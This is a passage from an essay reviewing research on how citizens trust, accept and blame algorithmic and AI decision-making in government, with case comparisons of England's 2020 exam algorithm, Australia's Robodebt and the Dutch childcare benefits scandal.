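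Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people still turn against an algorithm that makes mistakes if they learn about the mistakes. In one of their experiments, people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. On the last question, the assistant always argued against a correct answer that the participant felt sure of. Among people who had learned the correct answer after each earlier question, 67 per cent gave in to an assistant that had been right every time and 21 per cent to one that had been wrong every time. Without this feedback, 38 per cent gave in to the reliable assistant and 48 per cent to the unreliable one, a difference that could be chance.

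Another of their experiments compared AI with human advisers. The AI persuaded people in 83 per cent of conversations and the humans in 65 per cent. The researchers did not reveal whether an adviser was AI or human, but 94 per cent of those talking to the AI recognised it as an AI. An AI that had always been right won the final argument 90 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for an AI that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent. As in the 2015 studies, errors reduced trust in the AI more than trust in the human. But the AI was so much more persuasive overall that even one that had been right half the time was at least as persuasive as a human who had always been right.

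### From taking advice to accepting state power

Very little of this research concerns the state. The supplement by Qin and colleagues lists more than 80 articles, and only three mention police, government or public employees in their titles. Most of the others are about consumers, patients, drivers, job applicants or people taking advice. A person can ignore advice, but not a decision to stop their benefits.

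This probably means the experiments overstate acceptance. Both the 2016 studies and the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues indicate that people trust AI more when they can adjust it, override it or opt out. Where a government system allows an override, the power usually belongs to a caseworker. That may make the caseworker more willing to accept the software, but it gives the claimant no control. Job applicants are a closer parallel to benefit claimants because they can't overrule a rejection, although they can try another employer. Hiring is one of the areas in which people most want a human to decide.

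The preference for algorithms also seems weaker when people are asked who should decide than when they are asked whose advice they would take. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm across diverse settings were about equally divided, whereas 88 per cent backed the model over a stranger in the airline task. The questions and samples differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. Experiments that ask respondents about government decisions are a better test.

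The framework of Qin and colleagues is hard to apply when the people subject to a decision see it differently from the wider public. Fraud detection is a standard example of a task that people are happy to leave to AI, since it involves searching a great many records and seems to need no personal treatment. But a mother who has been flagged for benefit fraud, and has an unusual month of earnings to explain, wants someone to listen. Most taxpayers could approve of a system that the people it accuses find intolerable. Most welfare decisions have very little personal relevance for most voters, and the meta-analysis summarised by the American Marketing Association found that the preference for human advice weakens in such cases.

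Errors are also harder to see in government than in the forecasting experiments. The participants who abandoned the forecasting model had seen 10 or 15 of its forecasts, each with the right answer beside it. Citizens almost never get such a record for a government system. An agency may not know how many of its refusals were wrong, and the people wrongly refused may not appeal. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they can't see the errors or the algorithm itself. If that holds for government, a bad system can keep public approval for years because people don't know about its errors. Once the errors become public, it may lose that approval faster than a human office with the same record would, which gives some support to the resistance view.

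Even a perfect measure of trust in algorithms would not show whether someone consents to a use of power. A taxpayer might accept an algorithm's estimate of her income almost without question and still vote against letting the tax office read her bank statements. Her neighbour might ignore every recommendation a computer makes, yet support automatic speeding fines because they apply to councillors like everyone else. Consent depends on the quality of a judgment, but also on what the judgment is for, whether the person can contest it and who controls the people in charge.

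Neither the acquiescence view nor the resistance view can therefore rest on evidence about whether people like algorithmic advice. The experiments do provide some evidence about officials, whose cooperation a government needs until it can automate their work. In their last experiment, Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 national security professionals, most of them American government employees or contractors. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. A welfare caseworker who was equally reluctant to take advice would sometimes ignore a correct fraud warning, and would sometimes open the file and find that the software was wrong. Replacing caseworkers with software would remove both their mistakes in ignoring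 correct warnings and their checks on incorrect ones.

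## How citizens judge automated decisions by government

In 2025, the OECD asked people in its member countries how confident they were about six things that government agencies might achieve with AI: better-tailored services, lower costs, protection of personal information, human control over critical decisions, openness about where they use AI, and fair treatment. On average across countries, 35 per cent of people were confident about none of the six, 25 per cent about one or two, 19 per cent about three or four, and 22 per cent about five or six.

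People were more confident in the efficiency of government AI than in its fairness. About 43 per cent were confident that it would tailor services better and 42 per cent that it would reduce costs. Only 35 per cent expected fair treatment, 34 per cent openness and 32 per cent protection of their personal information. They were almost evenly split on whether humans would keep the final say in critical areas, with 37 per cent confident that they would and 36 per cent not confident.

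The OECD calls the 35 per cent "very skeptical", which overstates the opposition. Only answers of 6 or more counted as confident, so somebody who answered 5 to all six questions was in the same group as somebody who answered 0 to all six. Neutral answers were common, and between 9 and 11 per cent of people said they did not know, depending on the outcome they were asked about.

Many respondents knew little about AI. Half said they had a general idea of what it is, 40 per cent thought they could explain it to someone else, and 8 per cent were unfamiliar with it. Around three in ten of those who thought they could explain it were confident about at least five of the outcomes, compared with one in ten of those who were unfamiliar with it. Confidence was also higher among the more educated. Of people with less formal education, 42 per cent were confident about none of the outcomes, compared with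 28 per cent of the highly educated. Qin and colleagues found the reverse when they compared countries, so neither result reliably shows how education affects a person's views.

Opinion looks more favourable when the question is about reasons for using algorithms. Beatrice Magistro and her co-authors analysed answers from 17,000 people in 16 OECD countries and found that 55.6 per cent supported most of the reasons offered for algorithmic government. But a person can agree that shorter waiting times are a good reason to automate a benefits office and still doubt that the government will deliver them. People also seem more relaxed about a specific, modest use. In a separate OECD survey from 2024, 40 per cent thought that using AI to help process applications for social programmes was good for users, 25 per cent thought it was not, and 30 per cent were unsure.

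Individuals who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries where most people trust their institutions are not consistently more positive. In Norway, Iceland, Ireland, Britain and Estonia, among others, more than 40 per cent of people were confident about none of the outcomes they were asked about, while people in Korea and Switzerland were more hopeful. Across individuals, the best predictor of optimism was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. People who know little about AI may be basing their answers on their opinion of the current government.

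### What a paragraph about risk does

If opinions rest on so little knowledge, a small amount of information might change them a lot. The British experiment on tax administration, welfare benefits and bail, which led to the "failure by success" argument, measured the size of this effect. Its 1,198 participants each read short texts about all three services and had to spend at least 30 seconds on each text. Every text about AI listed its benefits, and some added a paragraph about one risk: dependency on AI, the opacity of its decisions or the difficulty of challenging them.

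After each text, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions, and said whether the state should use more AI, less, or about the same. Average trust was 3.21 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about human officials and 3.71 among those who had read only about AI's benefits. But the benefits text also increased the sense of losing control by 0.36 points.

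The added paragraphs had much larger effects. People's feeling of lost control averaged 4.14 for human officials, 5.36 when the text mentioned that decisions are hard to challenge, and 5.43 when it mentioned either dependency or opacity. Trust fell below its level for human officials, even though these texts all described the benefits too. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read about a risk then wanted the state to use less AI.

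These are big shifts from reading a single paragraph, and they support the resistance view to the extent that citizens read about such faults. But the comparison may have been harder on AI than real life would be, because no participant read about a human office with the same faults. Plenty of tax offices already make decisions that are hard to understand and slow to appeal, and reading about those failings might also have lowered trust.

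Oddly, three quite different risks also produced nearly identical results. Participants may have been reacting to bad news in general. But a pre-test with 301 people suggests that they did take in the particular message: those who read about dependency agreed far more strongly that the government could no longer function without AI, and those who read about appeals were less likely to think they could effectively challenge an unfair decision. These explanations may both be partly right. Participants gave their reactions within minutes, so nobody knows how long the alarm lasted.

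### Giving up accountability for better results

The British participants learned about a risk without having to weigh it against anything else. In the German conjoint study by König and colleagues, participants had to weigh safeguards against a price and a success rate. That study concluded that citizens are unlikely to demand accountable algorithms.

Each respondent made ten choices, each between two versions of an algorithm and no algorithm at all. For predicting burglaries, the versions differed in how many of every 100 burglaries they correctly predicted (5, 10 or 15), what they cost each household a year (6, 12 or 18 euros), who could see how they worked, and whether the people affected had a say in the design. The instructions warned that without transparency a bias might go unnoticed, such as the software working better in some districts than in others.

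From these choices the researchers estimated how much each feature adds to the appeal of an algorithm, which economists call its utility. For a respondent who picks one of two versions, A or B, the model implies

chance of picking B = 1 / (1 + e^(utility of A − utility of B))

Each extra burglary predicted per 100 added about 0.15 to utility. Letting the police see how the software worked added about 0.68, the same as predicting 4.5 more burglaries per 100. Suppose version A predicts 5 burglaries in 100 and the police understand it, while version B predicts 10 and only the manufacturer understands it. B's better prediction adds 0.75, slightly more than A's transparency adds, so about 52 per cent would pick B. If B predicts 15, about 70 per cent would.

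Predicting 9.5 burglaries in 100 instead of 5 nearly doubles the number police can anticipate, though König and colleagues call such gains small because they amount to few percentage points. For skin cancer, where real algorithms detect most cases, people valued transparency as much as a gain of a little over 6 percentage points in detection. Raising detection from 85 to 91 per cent would cut missed cancers from 15 in 100 to 9. Someone who would give up an audit for that improvement may still care about accountability.

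Other results in the study are more worrying for anyone counting on public vigilance. Respondents valued a thorough examination by independent experts no more than the police's own general understanding of the software. They also valued asking affected people for their opinions as much as requiring their consent. They could always choose to have no algorithm, but they preferred an opaque one that nobody had consulted them about if it predicted at least 10 of every 100 burglaries and cost 6 euros a year.

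Respondents had no firm standard for how effective an algorithm should be. Some saw algorithms that caught 5 to 15 per cent of cases, and others saw algorithms that caught 85 to 95 per cent, but those who saw the weaker ones were no more inclined to reject them. In an earlier round, telling people that a human expert predicted only 2.1 per cent of burglaries did not change their choices.

### Which safeguards people value

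*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with 2,143 people in Britain in December 2019. Respondents compared pairs of systems for processing work visas and residents' parking permits. One version of the parking task based permits on where the applicant lived, which left officials little discretion, and another based them on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change to a system raised or lowered its chance of being chosen.

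| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the algorithm's decisions are correct, instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| 90% are correct, instead of 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Each application costs £100, instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
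| Humans make 75% of the decision, instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Personal data not shared with other departments | not asked | +7 | +8 |

Horvath and colleagues conclude that cost and accuracy influenced people more than having a "human in the loop", meaning an official who stays involved in an automated decision. They are right, and the finding is awkward for governments that offer human involvement as their main reassurance. Where officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, people preferred to limit the human share of the decision to about a quarter. They may have suspected that officials would favour some applicants, though the experiment did not test this.

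But the table shows that people cared about more than results. In all three tasks, removing the right to appeal reduced support for a system by more than raising its accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent increased it. People were fairly indifferent to whether an official took part in the original decision, but cared much more about whether they could contest it.

*What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (Haim and Yogev, 2025), an American study, found strong demand for procedural safeguards. It asked 1,213 adults to judge five proposals for using algorithms in government programmes, each with nine features that varied at random. Participants found proposals more acceptable if they gave people notice, an explanation of the decision, the option of a hearing and a human in the process. Accuracy mattered most to judgements of efficiency, while the policy area mattered most to judgements of fairness and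 acceptability.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they made different comparisons. The British experiment on tax, welfare and bail compared AI with human officials. The permits experiment compared one AI system with another, so it could not show how many people would rather keep human officials.

The studies also tested different kinds of accountability. In the German experiment, transparency meant that the police or some experts could inspect the software. A hearing or an explanation would directly help a person whose street the police suddenly start patrolling every night, but such an inspection would not. The evidence is consistent with a public that modestly values oversight by institutions and places more value on remedies people could use themselves. If so, the two bodies of evidence are closer than their conclusions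 suggest, and König and colleagues might have found stronger support for accountability had they included a right of appeal.

The size of an effect also depends on the range of options. An algorithm that is right 99 per cent of the time makes one error in 100 decisions, while one that is right 80 per cent of the time makes 20. Accuracy was bound to look important across such a gap. If Horvath and colleagues had compared 97 with 99 per cent, it would almost certainly have looked less important, and appeals would have had a larger effect than accuracy.

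People's judgments also depend on what they are asked. In Haim and Yogev's study, the same people rating the same proposal gave most weight to accuracy when judging its efficiency, and to other factors when judging its acceptability. A government that wants to report public support can therefore ask which system works best, while a campaign group can ask which one is fair.

People also object more readily to algorithms in general than to an algorithm that offers them something. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) quotes a researcher behind a Dutch study, who said that in concrete situations the objections "suddenly fall away" and people focus on what they stand to gain. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* describes an American experiment with a similar result. Researchers assigned each participant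 a human or an algorithm to decide a matter, told them the cost, speed and accuracy of both, and let them switch. Participants preferred the algorithm in a number of common situations. Both studies gave participants information that a benefits claimant rarely has.

Some people don't believe the performance figures researchers give them for humans and algorithms. *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers (Extended Abstract)* describes an experiment that controlled for performance and still found a general preference for humans. This preference came from a subset of respondents who expected humans to do better in the real world, regardless of the performance described. Another group expected algorithms to do better. Both groups wanted much the same things from a decision-maker but disagreed about who would provide them. Some apparent objections on principle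 may therefore stem from beliefs about performance.

### Whether people can tell a strong safeguard from a weak one

The German respondents were not unusual in valuing a basic look at the software as highly as an independent audit. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (2023), Schiff, Schiff and colleagues gave 4,200 American adults short descriptions of police forces adopting AI. The descriptions varied in whether the local sheriff or the Federal Bureau of Investigation would use the tool, whether it would predict crime by the public or review cases for police misconduct, and whether there were concerns about the agency's resources and expertise.

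People were clearly more supportive of the tool when the local sheriff used it. They also trusted the sheriff's agency more to use it responsibly, and were more willing to pay extra tax or share personal data for it. On average, they had no preference between using the tool to monitor the public and using it to monitor the police, although Democrats leaned somewhat towards monitoring officers and Republicans towards predicting crime. The agency's capacity to use the tool properly did not affect support.

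This indifference matters because an incompetent agency with a powerful tool is likely to hurt people. The Dutch and British governments lost public confidence over their failed algorithms, not because citizens had examined the agencies' staffing beforehand. People appear to ask simply whether they trust whoever is in charge. Their preference for the sheriff may be sensible, since local officials know the area and residents can vote against them. But a local force is not necessarily more competent, and a small department may have nobody who understands the software.

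If an internal review earns as much approval as an independent audit, and a consultation as much as a requirement for consent, an agency has little reason to choose the more demanding option. Citizens would object to a system with no safeguards but accept one with weak safeguards. This claim is narrower than the usual acquiescence view and has better evidence behind it. A right of appeal may be harder to fake, because people who use it find out whether it works. People who depend on benefits may also judge these safeguards differently from the general public.

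### Whether people would accept an algorithm as a ruler

In most of these studies, officials use the algorithm but stay in charge. A few researchers have asked whether people would rather have the algorithm in charge. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) tested this with real money by letting participants choose whether a person or an algorithm would decide how to redistribute their earnings.

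The 212 participants, nearly all of them students, came from a German university's pool of volunteers. They earned tokens by luck (a coin toss), by effort (counting zeros in a grid) and by talent (solving a puzzle from an intelligence test). The researchers then paired them, told them what each had earned, and asked each person whether a human or an algorithm should decide how to divide the total. If the two disagreed, a random draw decided whose choice counted.

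The human was a stranger who had no stake in the result and was told only to make a fair decision. The algorithm was based on a survey that asked 506 people in Britain and Germany what they thought was fair in each situation. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76 per cent of them left the tokens where they were and 22 per cent split them equally, so the algorithm chose those options with probabilities of 76 and 22 per cent.

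Participants chose the algorithm 63 per cent of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected most to choose the human, because earlier research found that people dislike leaving moral decisions to machines. They had also expected people to favour the algorithm if the human might be biased. To test this, they told some pairs which of two paintings each player and the human decision-maker preferred, since even a trivial shared preference is known to make people favour their own side. Participants chose the algorithm at similar rates in both cases, 63 per cent of the time when the human shared their taste and 65 per cent when the human shared their opponent's.

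Once the decisions were made, participants rated those made by humans somewhat higher than those made by the algorithm, whatever the outcome. They most disliked decisions that followed no recognisable principle of fairness, which they found harder to accept than decisions based on a principle they disagreed with. Such a decision might reward effort for one kind of token and ignore it for another. Because the algorithm drew each part of its decision separately, 13 per cent of its decisions were inconsistent in this way, compared with 3 per cent of the humans'.

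The 63 per cent who chose the algorithm may have done so because it summarised the opinions of several hundred people, while the alternative was one stranger's opinion. Chugunova and Luhan doubt that participants were avoiding the risk of an eccentric individual, because people who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm. But participants might still have thought that a large survey was a better guide to what is fair. The choice also differed from one about government, because the stakes were low, with average earnings of less than nine euros, and the human was neither an expert nor someone the players could vote out.

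Older experiments suggest that the result isn't a fluke. *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (2018) reports that people trusted algorithms more than other sources of advice for predicting political events and repeat offending, even when told that humans were just as good. However, those algorithms only gave advice and had no power over the participants.

Surveys of the general population find less enthusiasm. For *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked people in Britain and Japan in November 2024 how much they would support AI performing "simple routine tasks" and "complex tasks" in government. On a scale from 1 to 5, the British averaged 2.72 for simple tasks and 2.23 for complex ones, and the Japanese averaged 3.08 and 2.75. The paper describes citizens in both countries as relatively open to AI in routine work. That description fits Japan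 better than Britain, where average support was below the midpoint of 3 even for simple tasks.

The wording of the question makes these numbers hard to use. It introduced both items as "uses of AI in politics", which may have led people to think of decisions by ministers when the researchers meant administrative tasks such as issuing parking permits. It gave no example of a complex task and did not specify whether AI would make the decision or help an official make it. Other surveys suggest that this last distinction matters a great deal. Pickering and colleagues cite British research from 2024 in which people strongly preferred that AI supply analysis and a human make the final decision. They also cite a 2023 survey by Pascal König, from the German team, in which people felt much the same about AI in complex administrative work as about AI-assisted political decisions.

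Another problem with asking people whether AI should replace politicians is that they may choose AI to express discontent with politicians. The British and Japanese answers give little sign that such discontent drives support for AI in administration. People in both countries who trusted the government were more favourable to using AI in administration, and the OECD found the same among individuals across its member countries. People seem to judge administrative AI as something the government does, and might answer differently if AI were the alternative to the government.

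People control any algorithm that governs, but surveys about algorithmic rulers tend to leave them out. In the token experiment, participants knew that the rules came from hundreds of ordinary people with nothing to gain. In a real government, a minister or a supplier would choose the data and decide what counts as fair. Someone who picks the algorithm because it has no interests of its own would therefore still be giving power to people with interests.

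## Who objects when an automated system does harm, and whom people blame

An automated welfare system that makes mistakes usually hurts a small part of the population. The people it wrongly refuses or accuses rarely have enough votes to change a government, so they depend partly on others to object on their behalf.

### Claimants and everybody else

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how many extra mistakes they would accept for faster decisions on benefits. These systems appeal to governments mainly because they are fast. Australia's welfare agency reported that it had processed 1.3 million unemployment claims in 55 days, work that would normally have taken two and a half years.

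In the first of three studies, 987 Americans, a fifth of them claimants, compared a public servant with an AI program. The public servant took eight weeks, while the AI was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 per cent more applicants. Participants rated 36 combinations of speed and error from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Among those who answered for themselves, saving one week made up for an extra 2.4 percentage points of wrongful rejections. Claimants favoured the AI less than other people did, with ratings 5.9 points lower on average.

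The second study involved 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom received Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. Participants tolerated more mistakes than those in the first study, accepting an error rate 5 percentage points higher for each week saved. Claimants were again less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by 5.7 points. This gap is modest, with a d of about 0.2, based on the standard deviation of 28.7 in ratings when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as the officials.

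A national average would still hide most of the gap between claimants and everyone else. Suppose claimants are 20% of the population and rate a system 40 on average, while the other 80% rate it 46. The overall average is 44.8, so a minister who designs the system around that figure will mostly follow the preferences of people who will never use it.

Non-claimants may also misjudge what claimants want. Dong and colleagues asked some claimants and non-claimants to answer as they thought the other group would. In the British study, they paid participants three pence for every guess within five points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' acceptance of AI by 4.2 points. They did no better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a claimant or expected to become one. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could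 be due to chance. In the American study, which did not pay for accuracy, both groups made errors of similar size (6.4 points for non-claimants and 4.8 for claimants).

In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants cared about accuracy to a similar degree, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both accuracy and speed. Dong and colleagues suspect that claimants have other priorities, which outsiders don't recognise. A voter who wants to help claimants could therefore support a faster system when claimants would rather wait.

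One result from Britain complicates the earlier finding that people value a right of appeal. Telling some participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant had no detectable effect on their willingness to let the AI decide, even though they believed it. Removing appeals did reduce support considerably in the experiment on visas and parking permits, but those respondents were comparing algorithms side by side. A right of appeal may make people prefer one algorithm to another without making them prefer it to an official.

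### Learning that an algorithm fails poorer families

*Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, by Johnson and Zhang (2025), measured how people react when they learn that an algorithm has harmed someone else. In November 2021 they asked 4,378 American parents how a school district should share out a limited number of tutors. Each parent compared one of four existing methods (a counsellor's judgment, requests from parents, a simple rule or a lottery) with an algorithm that predicted which students would have to repeat a year. Overall, 63 per cent thought the algorithm was fairer.

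The parents then read that the algorithm had wrongly rated students who often moved house as needing little help, because it lacked their earlier test scores. Many came from lower-income families, and none had been offered a tutor. Of the parents who had thought the algorithm fairer, 37 per cent now said the district should not use it.

Parents in the groups most exposed to the harm were more likely to turn against the algorithm. About 44 per cent of those with no education beyond high school did so, compared with 34 per cent of college graduates. Parents with incomes under $30,000 were about 8 points more likely to do so than those with incomes over $100,000. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly.

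So harm to a minority does lead unaffected people to object, and more than a third of the richest parents changed their minds. But most of the algorithm's supporters in every income group continued to support it. They may have had reason to, since Johnson and Zhang told them nothing about the biases of counsellors or pushy parents. The text also explained who had lost and why, which rarely happens outside an experiment.

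Many people miss an algorithm's bias even when they see its error rates. Utz (2024), in *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings*, showed 594 people the error rates of an algorithm that decided on bank loans. In one version it mistakenly granted loans to 10.8 per cent of men and 6.2 per cent of women, so it was more lenient towards men. Only 47 per cent of those who saw these figures said it favoured men, and 29 per cent said it favoured women. When the algorithm treated both sexes almost identically, only 30 per cent recognised this. Publishing error rates may therefore do little for public oversight unless somebody explains them.

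### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

People who recognise discrimination may be less angry about it when software is responsible. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) found this "algorithmic outrage deficit" in eight studies. Participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the screener of applications gave women lower ratings. Some participants read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and others that it was a self-learning algorithm.

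In the main test, with 770 Americans, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73.4 out of 100 when a person was responsible and 61.1 when an algorithm was (d = 0.42). Participants also saw the algorithm as less prejudiced, and the difference in outrage disappeared once the researchers controlled for this. The explanation makes intuitive sense, because people judge wrongdoing partly by its motive and few believe that software dislikes women. The difference in outrage was smaller in a British sample of about 1,500 people (d = 0.26).

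Ignorance about AI does not fully explain the deficit. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, it was largest for those who said they knew the most about AI and absent for those who said they knew the least.

An average outrage of 61 out of 100 is still high. The effect on the company's reputation was less clear than the effect on outrage at the discrimination itself. In one study, even before people learned of the discrimination, they were angrier at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one where a person did the screening. News of the discrimination then raised their anger at the algorithm-using company by less, so anger at the two companies ended up similar (64.5 and 60.2, a difference that could be chance). In another study, people who compared two discriminating companies judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly. In the last study,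 participants were less likely to find a discriminating company legally liable if it had used an algorithm.

An algorithm's lack of a motive doesn't always protect its developers and users from blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that when an AI system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, participants blamed its developer and user more, but blamed the system no more than before.

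### Whether governments escape the blame

All of Bigman's scenarios concern private employers, and there are reasons to expect people to judge a government more harshly. Citizens pay for it and can't take their benefit claims elsewhere. They may also suspect a minister of wanting to punish claimants or save money, even if they see no malice in the software. Much of the harm in public services also comes from error, which can happen without prejudice.

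Two survey experiments tested whether people blame government less when an algorithm does the harm, and they reached different results. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) found that 2,483 people in the Netherlands held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by staff. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) found that 1,098 people in China blamed the authorities less for an administrative error when AI had made it or helped to make it.

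The Dutch result is the better guide to democracies, but the Netherlands is an unusual case. The childcare benefits scandal had been in the news for years by the time of the survey, and the Dutch public was used to holding the state responsible for an algorithm. *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, suggested that the scandal had made Dutch civil servants more alert to algorithmic bias. Citizens of a country without such a scandal may be more forgiving. Nationality may not explain the whole difference between the two experiments, because one asked about discrimination and the other about administrative error.

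The Dutch respondents did assign a public body more responsibility for an algorithm it had developed itself than for one it had bought, a distinction governments could exploit. This matches older research on public services. *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, with 3,600 participants, found some support for the idea that contracting out a service reduces blame of politicians when it fails. Most agencies buy their software, so outsourcing could matter more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

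A related fear is that officials will hide behind an algorithm's advice. Legal scholars have argued that a judge who follows a risk score can point to it if the defendant reoffends, while a judge who overrides it will face a public outcry. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this argument with three samples of Americans chosen to resemble the national population. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In different versions, the judge decided alone, followed advice or went against it, and the advice came from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

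Participants blamed the algorithm for its bad advice, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. In the first two samples, with 2,765 people in all, judges who had followed the algorithm received slightly more blame than judges who had decided alone, by about 9 per cent of the length of the scale. Judges who had overridden it also received slightly more, by about 6 per cent of the scale. In the third sample, with 1,423 people, neither difference was distinguishable from chance. Some participants felt that a judge who had followed the algorithm had failed to do the job, and one wrote of judges that "they hold the office".

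Officials may nevertheless behave as though an algorithm will protect them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, in which a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely in borderline cases. The study's proposed explanation is that judges expect to receive less of the blame for a bad outcome if they followed the recommendation. If so, algorithms can weaken officials' independent judgment even though the public would hold those officials responsible.

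The judge in this experiment was also easy to blame, because participants knew who had made the decision. With a fully automated system, there may be no such person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments. In one, based on publicised AI failures, participants judged the AI's conduct more wrong, but not the conduct of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In others, participants blamed machines more than people, less, or about the same, depending on the comparison. Algorithms do not consistently shield governments from blame. The risk that they will seems greatest where a supplier built the system and no official made the individual decision.

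### Three failures compared

In the spring of 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each student's grades in A-levels, the exams that decide university places, and to rank the students in each subject. Its algorithm then adjusted the grades to fit each school's past results. A brilliant student at a school with a poor record could lose a top grade because nobody there had recently earned one. Ofqual relied on teachers' predictions for very small classes, which are more common in private schools, and those predictions tended to be generous.

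Students received their results on 13 August 2020. The algorithm had lowered 39 per cent of the teachers' grades, about 280,000. Students protested outside the education department, lawyers prepared challenges, and MPs from the governing Conservative Party complained. Scotland had already abandoned a similar system after a week. England abandoned its own on 17 August and gave students their teachers' grades where these were higher. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, later blamed a "mutant algorithm". The head of Ofqual and the education department's top civil servant lost their posts that month, but the education secretary kept his for another year.

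Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme that looked for overpaid welfare benefits. The government piloted it in 2015 and introduced it fully in 2016. It took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then earned nothing and claimed unemployment benefit in the second half. The scheme would calculate her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had truthfully reported none. The agency would tell her that she had been overpaid, and she would have to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before. Officials had previously examined about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, and the automated scheme could send that many letters in a week.

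By January 2017 the scheme was national news, and people with false debts were sharing their stories online. A Senate committee called for its suspension that June. A member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals had already ruled that the method had no legal basis, but the tribunal didn't publish such rulings, and the government didn't lodge an appeal, which would have brought the question into open court. Voters re-elected the government in May 2019, while the scheme was still running. That November, the government stopped basing debts on averaged income alone. Days later, in a Federal Court case brought with the help of legal aid lawyers, it conceded that such a debt was unlawful. By then the scheme had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government lost the May 2022 election, and the new Labor government set up a royal commission, which condemned the scheme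 in July 2023.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud from the mid-2000s. It often demanded back a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 an algorithm helped to select claims for checking, and it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Harsh rules also caused much of the harm, and politicians had demanded tougher enforcement after news reports in 2013 of benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs.

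The courts upheld the harsh rules for years, until the highest administrative court changed its position in October 2019. By then a lawyer for some of the parents, two MPs and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL had exposed the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Nederland Rechtsstaat's *An administrative algorithmic decision is more than a sum of its parts* puts the damages owed to victims at more than €900 million, and official estimates of the total cost of redress are several billion euros.

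Two months after the resignation, the prime minister's party, the VVD, came first in the general election with 34 of the 150 seats, one more than before. The four parties of the fallen coalition gained two seats between them and formed the next government. The Socialist Party, to which one of the two persistent MPs belonged, fell from 14 seats to 9. The other MP, Pieter Omtzigt, founded a party that won 20 seats in 2023 but lost them all two years later.

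| | English exam grades | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number harmed | About 280,000 lowered grades | About 433,000 people | Roughly 40,000 parents, and their children |
| Visibility | Everyone received results on the same morning | Individual letters, but national news by January 2017 | Individual demands, with wide coverage only from 2018 |
| Time to reversal | 4 days | Almost 3 years after it became national news | Over 10 years after the first false accusations |
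| Who forced it | Students, parents, MPs and the threat of lawsuits | Claimants, legal aid lawyers and a court case | A lawyer, journalists and members of parliament |
| Next national election | Government lost in July 2024, almost 4 years later | Government won in May 2019 with the scheme still running | Largest governing party won in March 2021 |

### Why one reversal took four days

Neither the number of people harmed nor publicity explains the difference in speed. Robodebt affected at least as many people as the exam algorithm, and it was well known for almost three years before the government stopped it. Even the second of the four steps, with widespread public objection, was therefore not enough to stop it quickly.

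The exam students had several advantages over people on benefits. They all received the bad news at once, which made it easy to organise. They came from every social class and every constituency, and nobody suspected them of cheating. University places were about to fill up, so the government couldn't wait for the anger to pass. It could also use the teachers' grades instead, at very little cost to the treasury.

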